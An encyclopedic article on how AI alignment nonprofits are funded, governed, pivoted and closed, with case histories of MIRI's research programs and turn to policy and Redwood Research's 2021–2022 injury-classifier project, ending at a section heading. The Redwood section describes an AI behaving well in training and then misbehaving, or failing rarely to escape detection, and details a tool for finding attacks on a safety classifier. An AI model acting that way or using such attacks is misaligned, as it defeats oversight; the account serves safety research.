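# Spin-offs, pivots and closures among alignment research nonprofits

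## How alignment nonprofits are funded, governed and brought to an end

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the largest models. Others work at independent nonprofits, most of them small. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000. Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, and METR, which measures what such models can do unaided, began in the 2020s. Other organizations support researchers by training them, providing office space or passing on funding.

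Over the past quarter century, alignment research nonprofits have split, replaced one research program with another, turned into companies and shut down. The reasons vary much more than the legal and financial rules that apply, so it helps to understand the rules before looking at individual cases.

An alignment nonprofit produces mostly papers, code and advice. It gives most of this work away and sells little or nothing. It spends donors' money on salaries (usually the largest expense), office space and compute, which is rented time on the specialized processors that train and run AI models. Compute spending depends on the research, and can range from almost nothing for a group that proves theorems to large sums for one that trains models.

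### Charities, boards and hosts

In the United States, founders typically set up a nonprofit corporation under state law and then apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, the group must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, which matters when researchers turn to policy. Donors to exempt groups can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

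Nobody owns a nonprofit corporation, so its founders have no equity to sell. A board of directors controls it, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and is responsible for its finances. The IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* states that a charity may not serve private interests, including those of its creator and the creator's family. A charity can pay a founder a fair salary, but not a share of any surplus.

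A public benefit corporation (PBC) can be a for-profit company or a nonprofit, depending on the state. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, it is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In California, it is an ordinary nonprofit, which may not distribute profits to anyone, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. The state's for-profit version is called a "benefit corporation". A research group in Berkeley could therefore change from a charity to a for-profit company and still be called a public benefit corporation.

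New projects often lack charitable status, but they can work under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds their money and takes legal responsibility for them, usually in exchange for a percentage of their income. Some funders require projects without charitable status to have a sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, accepts nonprofits only if they or their host have charity status, and it cannot recommend money for an independent researcher without a sponsor.

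The project starts sooner this way, but the host carries the legal risk and so has a say in what the project does. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, had a similar influence on a grantmaking program it housed, the Long-Term Future Fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, one of the fund's managers, writing in a personal capacity, described tailoring grants to what CEA could handle. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. The manager thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA to make, but did not want to keep making it.

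### Where the money comes from

Four funders recur in the history of these groups.

- Open Philanthropy, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced as its own former name that November, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- SFF runs grant rounds in which invited evaluators advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on where to give.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026.
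- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange during 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt that November.

These funders differ greatly in size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that describes many of its own figures as best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 at about $400 million across 226 grants, or roughly $1.8 million each. It lists SFF at $35 million across 89 grants, or roughly $390,000 each. LTFF's grants were much smaller. EA Funds, the CEA program that ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totaling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each.

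A group can therefore start on LTFF money and grow on SFF money, but once it has twenty staff and a compute bill, there has usually been only one funder able to cover most of its costs. A group that lost that funder's confidence would struggle to replace the money. Other large funders may now be emerging. The *Bulletin* projects that funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will rise from $60 million in 2025 to about $350 million in 2026, and that funding from the OpenAI Foundation will rise from nothing to $250 million. EA Funds argues that the field is about to have more money than organizations able to use it.

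A charity can spend an unrestricted grant on anything within its purposes, but it can spend a restricted grant only on what the donor named, such as a particular study or a summer program. A group that abandons a line of research may therefore be left with money it can't spend on its other work.

### Five months of cash and a six-month wait

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds. The following budget is invented but not unusual.

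An alignment nonprofit has eight staff. Each month it spends $110,000 on pay and benefits, $20,000 on compute, $12,000 on its office and $8,000 on accounting, insurance and legal help, for a total of $150,000. On January 1 it holds $900,000, but a donor has restricted $150,000 of that to a fellowship program in the autumn. The remaining $750,000 gives it five months of runway. The director has been expecting a renewal grant of $1.8 million, a full year's budget, to arrive on January 1. The funder now postpones it to July 1.

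| Month | Usable cash at start | Spending due | Usable cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $750,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| February | $600,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| March | $450,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| April | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| May | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| June | $0 | $150,000 | cannot pay |

The group misses its June payroll even though a year's funding is due on July 1. It is short by $150,000. It has exactly that amount in the bank for the fellowship, but the directors may not spend it on payroll unless the donor releases it.

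In practice, a nonprofit has to start closing before its money runs out. Suppose an orderly closure costs $300,000, counting two months' pay for the staff, the rest of the lease, and lawyers and accountants. The board then has to decide by the end of March, while it still has that much. If it waits until May in the hope of good news, it may be unable to pay people what it owes them.

It could cut costs instead. If the director had known on January 1 that the wait would last six months, cutting spending to $125,000 a month would have been enough. By April 1, the director has $300,000 for the next three months and must cut the budget by a third. That means giving up all the compute and slightly more than two of the eight salaries, not counting severance. The researchers with the best outside offers may already have left. EA Funds similarly says that applicants who cannot get money in time take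 a PhD place or a secure job, and their projects do not happen.

Waits of this length are normal. An SFF round takes six to eight months and pays out only after the fund announces its recommendations. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on April 22, with results due in September. The evaluators change, and SFF tells past grantees that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more. SFF also makes smaller, earlier awards called Speculation Grants, which most organizations receive within a month of approval. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds got one. Whether such an award covers the gap depends on the organization's payroll. Even an average full SFF grant from 2025 would fund the invented group for only about eleven weeks, and an average LTFF grant for less than nine days.

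### The asset rule

A charity has no owners and cannot give its remaining money to the people who ran it when it closes, whereas a failed company's owners receive whatever is left after creditors are paid. According to the IRS's *Organizational test*, a 501(c)(3) organization must permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose, and on dissolution they must go to such a purpose or to a government for public use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an organization fails the test from the start if its articles would distribute its assets to its members on dissolution.

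In California, home to many alignment groups, state law also irrevocably dedicates a charitable corporation's assets to charity. According to the Attorney General's *Guide*, directors who no longer want to run the corporation as a charity can dissolve it, but they cannot take the assets back and must pass them to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

This is why a board cannot give a promising project to a start-up, even one founded by its own researchers for good reasons. Donors gave, and took tax deductions, on the understanding that nobody would profit privately, and a gift to a company would turn their money into shareholders' wealth. A company can buy what the charity owns if it pays a fair price and the proceeds stay in charity. If the charity itself wants to become a company, or merge with one, it needs the Attorney General's prior written consent. To sell substantially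 all its assets outside the ordinary course of its work, it must generally give the Attorney General 20 days' written notice under section 5913 of the California Corporations Code.

The rule covers less at an alignment nonprofit than it would at a hospital, because much of an alignment group's value isn't legally an asset. The rule applies to cash, equipment, unpublished code, datasets and perhaps the group's name, but not to published papers, which anyone may already use, or to researchers, who can resign and join a company the same day.

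The California Attorney General's *Dissolution* page sets out the steps for closing a nonprofit corporation in order. First, the board, the members if there are any, or both vote to wind up. The corporation files a certificate of that vote with the Secretary of State and sends it to the Attorney General's charity registry. It then asks the Attorney General for a letter waiving objections. The request includes the reasons for closing, each proposed recipient and amount, an explanation of how the recipient's purposes match its own, whether any of the money is restricted, and three years of accounts. The corporation can file its final certificate only after it receives the waiver.

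The charity must also file a final return with the IRS by the 15th day of the fifth month after it ends. On a schedule attached to the return, it lists what it distributed, when, at what fair market value and to whom. It must also disclose whether any of its officers or directors will govern, control or have a financial interest in the recipient, and name them. Such overlap is common in a field this small, and the form does not forbid it.

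### Four kinds of change

Closure is one of several ways in which an organization can stop being what it was.

- A spin-off happens when a team or product leaves its parent organization and becomes a separate legal entity. If the new entity is a charity, the parent can usually give it money and equipment outright; if it is a company, the asset rule applies. Coefficient Giving has a history of this sort: GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities to donors, describes how the funder began as its partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation and became independent that June.
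- In a pivot, an organization keeps its legal identity but replaces its main line of work. The board, bank account and tax status can all stay the same, though grants restricted to the old work may not follow. A new name alone is not a pivot.
- A wind-down is a planned closure in which staff, money, data and duties are handed on or ended in order. It costs money, and the board has to start while there is some.
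- Dormancy means that the legal entity survives but does little or no work.

LTFF wound down in 2026. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for existing applications and other projects within the fund's remit. They kept control of allocating that money, reasoning that donors had trusted their judgment in particular. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to a new CEA fund, with its own staff and name, as a seed grant. Because LTFF was a project of CEA and not a corporation, it could close without the state procedure described above, as can most projects under a fiscal sponsor.

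### Why failure is hard to see

An alignment nonprofit lacks two signals that a business gets when its product is useless. Customers stop paying the business and, if it is listed, its share price may drop well before that. Donors pay for the nonprofit's work, while any benefit goes to people who have never heard of the group, so it has no sales to lose when a paper turns out to be wrong.

Alignment research groups are hard to judge early because it may take years to tell whether a research bet was a good one, and a careful negative result can be worth having. Funders plan for this. EA Funds tells prospective donors that most early-stage grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional large success makes up for the rest. This is a sensible policy for a whole portfolio but nearly useless for judging a single grantee, because two years without results is what one would expect both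 from a bad group and from a good group with an unlucky idea.

That leaves grant renewals as the closest thing to a market signal. They are somewhat informative because evaluators read the work and often know it well, but the evaluators are also the group's colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the nine of its twelve evaluators who agreed to be named, and two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. A reader who commented on LTFF's closing notice expected much of the remaining money to go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it, and thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. Insiders are probably the only people able to judge a field's research, but they may be slow to put in writing that a friend's five-year program has failed.

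Public filings mainly cover a charity's finances. Annual returns show income and spending, and a final return shows where the assets went, but neither shows how good the research was. California's waiver request requires a closing charity to state its reasons, but a charity that pivots within the same charitable purposes or goes dormant does not have to explain why. A very small charity can keep its federal tax exemption by submitting a short electronic notice each year, and one that submits nothing loses the exemption only after missing three years in a row.

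## MIRI's research programs and its turn to policy, 2000–2026

MIRI has changed its main line of work five times since 2000 while remaining the same charity. It has published its reasons for most of these changes, so its history is unusually well documented for a field in which boards rarely have to explain their decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong when he first looked into how to make such a system safe, and around 2003 the organization turned from speeding up AI to aligning it.

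From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, after the 2012 summit it sold the conference, dropped its old name (the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence) and shifted its effort from public outreach to mathematics.

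### Agent Foundations

The mathematical program that began in 2013 became known as Agent Foundations. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Textbook models usually place the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. An advanced AI system would be a small part of the world it reasons about, and it might be able to rewrite its own code. MIRI's researchers thought that nobody could yet describe, even in principle, how such a system should reason. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, making agents tolerant of errors, and specifying what they should value.

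One of the problems concerns an AI system that builds its own successor. Suppose the system acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of mathematics T, that the action is safe. It now has the chance to build a faster and cleverer successor that follows the same rule. Before doing so, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict what a cleverer system will do, so it needs a general argument:

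1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about safety is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will be safe.

The second step fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P itself. The system can therefore show that T's proofs are reliable only where it has already proved the conclusion, and a successor is of little use if its maker must verify every action in advance. The system could instead build a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system that T can prove trustworthy, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

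MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It is part of the wider tiling agents problem, which is to determine when an agent that can modify itself or build other agents will preserve the properties that made it safe. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes the problem more broadly as determining when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail. This version also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

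The program produced published results, including logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It produced nothing a company could build into a product, and MIRI did not expect it to. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the goal as "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He quoted MIRI board member Anna Salamon, who said that without the idea of deconfusion she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". A donor who did not share this idea had little else by which to judge the work.

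### The 2017 program

In 2017 MIRI added a second program that relied much more on programming and soon became its main focus, while Agent Foundations continued. The new directions came from ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a predecessor around 2015.

The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in small steps to reduce errors. Gradient descent can produce a capable system without anyone understanding how it works inside. MIRI wanted an equally widely applicable method that produced systems people could understand and direct from the start, even if they were slower and less efficient. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested that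 way before.

MIRI staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding an unusual kind of mathematician, but that it could now use good engineers too. MIRI set out to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019.

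Little more is publicly known, because in 2018 MIRI stopped publishing new results by default. It feared that insights into the foundations of AI could help others build dangerous systems sooner. The policy covered the technical details of the whole program, and results in older areas were also slow to come out. Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and promised to publish a paper on it soon, or at least eventually.

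Soares acknowledged that the work would be hard to assess. Most outsiders would see no practical interest in it, he said, and the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He nonetheless said that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

### "Largely failed"

Two years later, the project was no longer MIRI's main effort. At the end of 2019, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

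Soares did not know why the research was moving too slowly. The researchers might have done the work badly, the problem might simply be very hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. MIRI believed that the field had to solve alignment before someone built AI with human-level general ability, so he argued that a program moving too slowly was worth dropping even if it might have succeeded eventually. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the research, others moved to new experiments, and others left.

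Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others. It held no winter fundraiser, partly because it wanted to settle its plans before asking donors to support them.

Because MIRI kept its code and technical write-ups secret, another group that wanted to try something similar still cannot find out whether the theory was wrong or the execution was poor. Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure. Demski, who worked at MIRI through this period, thought that secretive research went significantly more slowly because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. He also recalled a general expectation that something would happen if MIRI came up with a good enough idea, but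 it was never clear to him what.

An employee who answered donors' questions under MIRI's 2025 fundraising post said, stressing that this was a personal opinion, that a large research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but it sounds like the 2017 program.

### Lost hope in research, new hope in governments

The failure of the 2017 program did not by itself turn MIRI into a policy organization. In December 2020 its leaders listed three possible futures, all of them research plans: housing a range of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying parts of the old program forward.

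MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better approach. It supported Agent Foundations and the remains of the 2017 program on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers, and published essays explaining why it thought the situation was dire. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest from 2019 to 2024. Roko, a forum user, later reported that MIRI had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022.

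In 2023, MIRI began to put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, who had recently succeeded Soares as its head, explained the change in the January 2024 update. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later.

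Bourgon gave two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time remained. In a fall 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate of the time until AI reached human-level general ability was nine years.

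MIRI had also become more optimistic about governments. Until recently, it had considered an enforceable international agreement so difficult that a technical solution seemed the better hope, despite little progress. Then the public reaction to warnings about AI surprised it. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday outcome was.

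The evidence for the first reason is mostly MIRI's own experience and its judgment of other people's work. The evidence for the second shows that influential people were willing to listen, but not that they would halt a profitable industry. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan looked worse. Because the case for the pivot compared two options that were both unlikely to work, a critic could reject it by thinking research slightly more promising or government action slightly less so.

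### Disagreement inside and outside

In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was what MIRI did best and should remain a substantial focus. She wanted more empirical staff and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a company met them. She thought this kind of evidence, aimed at government scientists and decision makers in AI companies, was scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation.

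MIRI has since done some of what she asked for. Its Technical Governance Team studies how an agreement could be monitored, for example by tracking the chips used to train AI models. The team also helped draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. But research is no longer MIRI's main focus.

One reader raised another objection in a comment on MIRI's update on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein solved the problem by dropping it. The commenter thought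 that people might solve alignment within ten years and wanted more of them to develop their own approaches.

The first reply called this a great comment and was sympathetic to most of it. The objection weakens any claim that alignment is impossibly hard, but MIRI argued that alignment would not be solved in time. MIRI's researchers expected to have about ten years, and the timing of sudden breakthroughs is unpredictable. One participant who defended MIRI's position conceded that it depended on there being too little time, and that they would otherwise have been much less keen on government intervention.

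A critic who had argued with MIRI since 2011 thought it had a pattern of overconfidence: it had once been too sure that it could solve alignment quickly, and was now too sure that nobody could. A mistake in a large public campaign could also discredit other people who wanted a pause. A related worry was that MIRI would lose its audience if alignment research appeared to go well for a few years. MIRI's defenders answered that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf added that policymakers did not have to accept its estimate of how hard alignment is, since they could see for themselves that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it.

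### The end of the Agent Foundations team

The Agent Foundations team outlasted the 2017 program by several years, but it depended on support from Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up. As AI advanced, the two men came to doubt that the team's work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and its members would continue as independent researchers.

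MIRI's leaders had considered giving the Agent Foundations team a different focus, or making it an independent group funded by restricted donations with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, an arrangement MIRI already had with another research project, AI Impacts. They decided against both. A LessWrong commenter asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not support research that could make use of the extra time. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and might support more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep funding it. He thought it was good that the work existed.

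Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision and then on looking for money and work. More than a month after leaving, he had no grant, and he opened a page where readers could support him monthly. He planned to keep working on the tiling problem, this time in public.

Some outsiders thought the separation might be healthy. One had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team decided that it would do better at an organization that believed in its work. This person was by then helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor. Most of them seemed likely to get one, though they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. The team's ideas are still well regarded inside MIRI, and the employee who dismissed the later research push called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at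 the time".

### Work and finances in 2026

MIRI now works mainly on persuading the public and governments. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. When it came out, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty to halt development. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel that comments on AI news. The channel also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will listen to its view of the long-term risks. At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research.

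MIRI says that members of Congress have told it the book influenced their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive. It also says it is not yet clear how much of this will lead to action.

The change is easier to measure in MIRI's accounts. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors signed in July 2026, divide its spending as follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
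|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Research fell from half of MIRI's spending to less than a quarter, while outreach rose from about a quarter to half. The research figures probably overstate spending on alignment research, since MIRI counts most of its governance work as research in its budgets.

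MIRI could afford this change because it had reserves from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, when it was still known for alignment research. In 2024 it took in less than $600,000 in donations and grants, about a tenth of what it spent, and covered most of its spending from those reserves. This let it drop one program, spend two years looking for another and hire new teams before it had to seek donors' support. But its net assets shrank from $19.7 million at the start of 2024 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025, and MIRI did not know how many of its old funders would pay for the new strategy.

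MIRI tested this in December 2025 with its first fundraiser in six years. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the appeal raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. In January an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

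By June 2026 MIRI reported that these donations had roughly tripled its reserves. Its net assets at the end of 2025, the matching money and the two large gifts add up to about $27 million, before any 2026 spending. That would cover more than three years at the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026, compared with its usual target of two years. Moskovitz supplied about 60 percent of the new money, and his fortune also funded the Open Philanthropy grants that had been MIRI's largest source of support in 2020.

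## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2021–2022

In August 2021, while MIRI was looking for something to replace its failed research program, a new Berkeley nonprofit called Redwood Research began trying to build a language model that would never continue a story by describing an injury. Thirteen months later, it reported that it had fallen well short. Outsiders can examine this failure much more closely than MIRI's because Redwood had published its adversarial data, its trained models and its own view of what went wrong.

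### A laboratory for other people's ideas

That October, Redwood Research described its plans in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. It had ten staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive, Bill Zito ran operations, and Buck Shlegeris, who had spent a few years doing outreach for MIRI, was chief technology officer. Thomas sat on the three-person board with Paul Christiano, who ran a small theoretical research group called ARC, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy.

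Redwood planned to do applied research by collecting ideas from alignment researchers across the field, hiring engineers to try them out, and managing the projects. It guessed that about 100 people worldwide were working on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. It thought an organization that worked only on alignment would find it easier to stay focused on the important problems than a team inside an AI company would. The drawback was that such an organization would be farther from the best machine learning researchers and the newest models.

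Redwood's work could matter only if AI companies used it, because Redwood was not trying to build advanced AI. Its leaders expected a company to adopt a safety technique when the pressure to do so exceeded the inconvenience. They hoped to reduce the inconvenience by testing techniques on a small scale and solving the practical problems first.

One questioner asked them to imagine that Redwood had achieved nothing useful by 2027. They replied that Redwood might have run its research badly, run it well on a project that proved too hard, or completed its projects and found that they didn't help. They thought the last of these was a big risk. They said that a project that didn't work would look most like a failure if someone could have known in advance why it wouldn't work.

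### Why a story must not contain an injury

Christiano, who sat on Redwood's board, had proposed the first project. He disclosed both facts in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* and warned that he might be biased. He divided the risk from misaligned AI into two parts. First, an AI system might be so clever that people could not tell whether its actions were terrible until it was too late. Second, people might be able to recognize a terrible action, but the system might behave well throughout training and do something terrible afterward.

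Redwood's project was about the second part. Suppose developers have a trustworthy but slow check, such as a panel of people who study each action. They can use it during training, but they can't run it on every action of a system that millions of people use. When a single failure could be catastrophic, a good average score isn't enough, so the system has to learn to pass the check every time, including in situations that never came up in training.

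Redwood looked for a small version of this problem that it could study with existing models. The system would read three sentences of a story and write a fourth, without introducing a new injury or making an existing one worse. Human readers served as the slow check. Injury was an arbitrary choice of catastrophe, but it was practical because no computer program could define it exactly, ordinary people could recognize it, and even small models could avoid it fairly well.

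Redwood defined an injury as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Because the stories were fan fiction, its labelers also had to ask about the Terminator and about vampires, which are undead but humanlike. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count.

According to Redwood Research, the first goal was a system so reliable that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The staff planned to offer a bounty for finding a failure once they knew of none themselves. They set no target failure rate, but wanted one low enough that reaching it would require something new. In a second stage, they planned to train the story generator itself to avoid injuries, but they later decided this was not very important and concentrated on the filter.

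The early filters failed in simple ways. One accepted "It had the effect that you'd expect" as the continuation of a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger.

### How the filter worked

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described the finished system, which had two parts. The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model that Redwood had trained further on fan fiction. The team had taken the stories in alphabetical order of file name and stopped early, so the training data included many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, and the model tended to add him to other stories.

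The classifier was a separate, smaller model that read the prompt and the proposed sentence and estimated the probability that the sentence contained an injury. Redwood trained it on about 166,000 examples labeled by contractors. When a labeler was unsure, the team counted the example as an injury.

To continue a story, the system went through these steps:

1. The generator proposes a sentence.
2. The classifier scores it.
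3. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the system prints the sentence.
4. Otherwise it throws the sentence away and the generator proposes another, up to 100 times.

A lower threshold makes the system safer, but one that is too low lets only dull sentences through. Redwood therefore asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences without knowing which was which. If filtering didn't affect quality, they would prefer the filtered sentence half the time. The team chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that people still preferred the filtered sentence at least 48 percent of the time.

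That threshold was about 0.2 percent. The system rejected more than half of the sentences the generator proposed, yet readers hardly noticed a difference in quality. This was one of the project's clearest successes, though the choice of task may have helped. Most fiction is not fight scenes, and a story can usually continue just as well without anyone getting hurt.

### Attacking the filter

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Redwood began by paying contractors to write short passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5 percent. It collected 1,492 of these for training and retrained the classifier partway through so that the contractors would have to find new weaknesses. It then had GPT-3, a larger language model, rewrite the passages with different names and details, which produced another 12,514 examples,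 all labeled by people.

As the classifier improved, contractors found it harder to invent attacks from scratch. Redwood built them a tool that started with a passage the classifier already labeled injurious. Contractors could click on any word to see plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the classifier's score. The tool also highlighted the words most likely to affect the score.

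In one example, the narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building. The classifier scored this passage at 67 percent. The attacker replaced binoculars with a rifle, accepted a long series of suggested words and rewrote parts by hand. Twenty-two minutes later, the passage still contained "mummified rotting bodies," but its score was below 0.3 percent. Much of it no longer made sense, which the rules allowed. Redwood wanted to find every weakness in the classifier, including those its own generator would never expose, because a future AI system might look for them deliberately.

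The tool produced 4,904 more training examples. The team again retrained the classifier only once while collecting them.

Redwood also tried to automate the attacker, but ran into a difficulty that would apply to more advanced systems too. A language model that can reliably write injurious sentences the classifier misses must encode information about injuries that the classifier lacks, and developers could use that information to build a better classifier. In practice, the automated attacker often produced harmless sentences that one version of the classifier had wrongly rejected, and its output became repetitive.

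### Two ways to measure reliability

An AI system could avoid being caught misbehaving in training by waiting for clear signs that training was over, or by misbehaving at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so during training but would eventually do so in use. Redwood's two main measurements roughly matched these possibilities. Redwood asked people to attack the classifier with strange inputs, and estimated how often the classifier failed on ordinary stories.

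For the second measurement, Redwood had to correct for differences in the classifier's acceptance rate between prompts. If the classifier accepted nine out of ten continuations of a dinner scene but only one out of ten continuations of a sword fight, a random sample of accepted sentences would contain few from sword fights. In use, however, the system keeps trying until it finds an acceptable sentence for each prompt, so sword fights would make up a larger share of its output. Redwood therefore weighted each accepted sentence by one divided by the acceptance rate for its prompt. In this example, a dinner sentence would count about 1.1 times and a sword fight sentence 10 times. The estimated failure rate was the total weight of the accepted sentences with injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences.

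The team compared classifiers trained with and without adversarial examples, keeping the total number of training examples the same. Contractors attacked a different classifier each day without knowing which one it was. The timings below come from Redwood's May 2022 announcement of the results.

| System | Injurious sentences on ordinary stories | Contractor time per successful attack with the tool |
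|---|---|---|
| Generator without a filter | about 2.4% | not applicable |
| Filter before adversarial training | 0.003% | 13 minutes |
| Filter after adversarial training | 0.002% | 26 minutes |

The filter reduced injuries on ordinary stories by a factor of about 800. Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary training and the strict threshold rather than adversarial training. The difference between 0.003 and 0.002 percent is too small to be meaningful, because each of the two classifiers missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a few undetected failures on heavily weighted prompts could make the true rates substantially higher.

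The two sentences the final classifier missed were also ambiguous. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could mean he had been injured or drunk.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Later classifiers blocked most of the attacks written against earlier ones, while attacks written against the final classifier usually worked on earlier ones. This suggests that training fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones. But Redwood had aimed for a system that nobody could break, and a contractor could still break this one in less than half an hour.

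### From progress to "well short"

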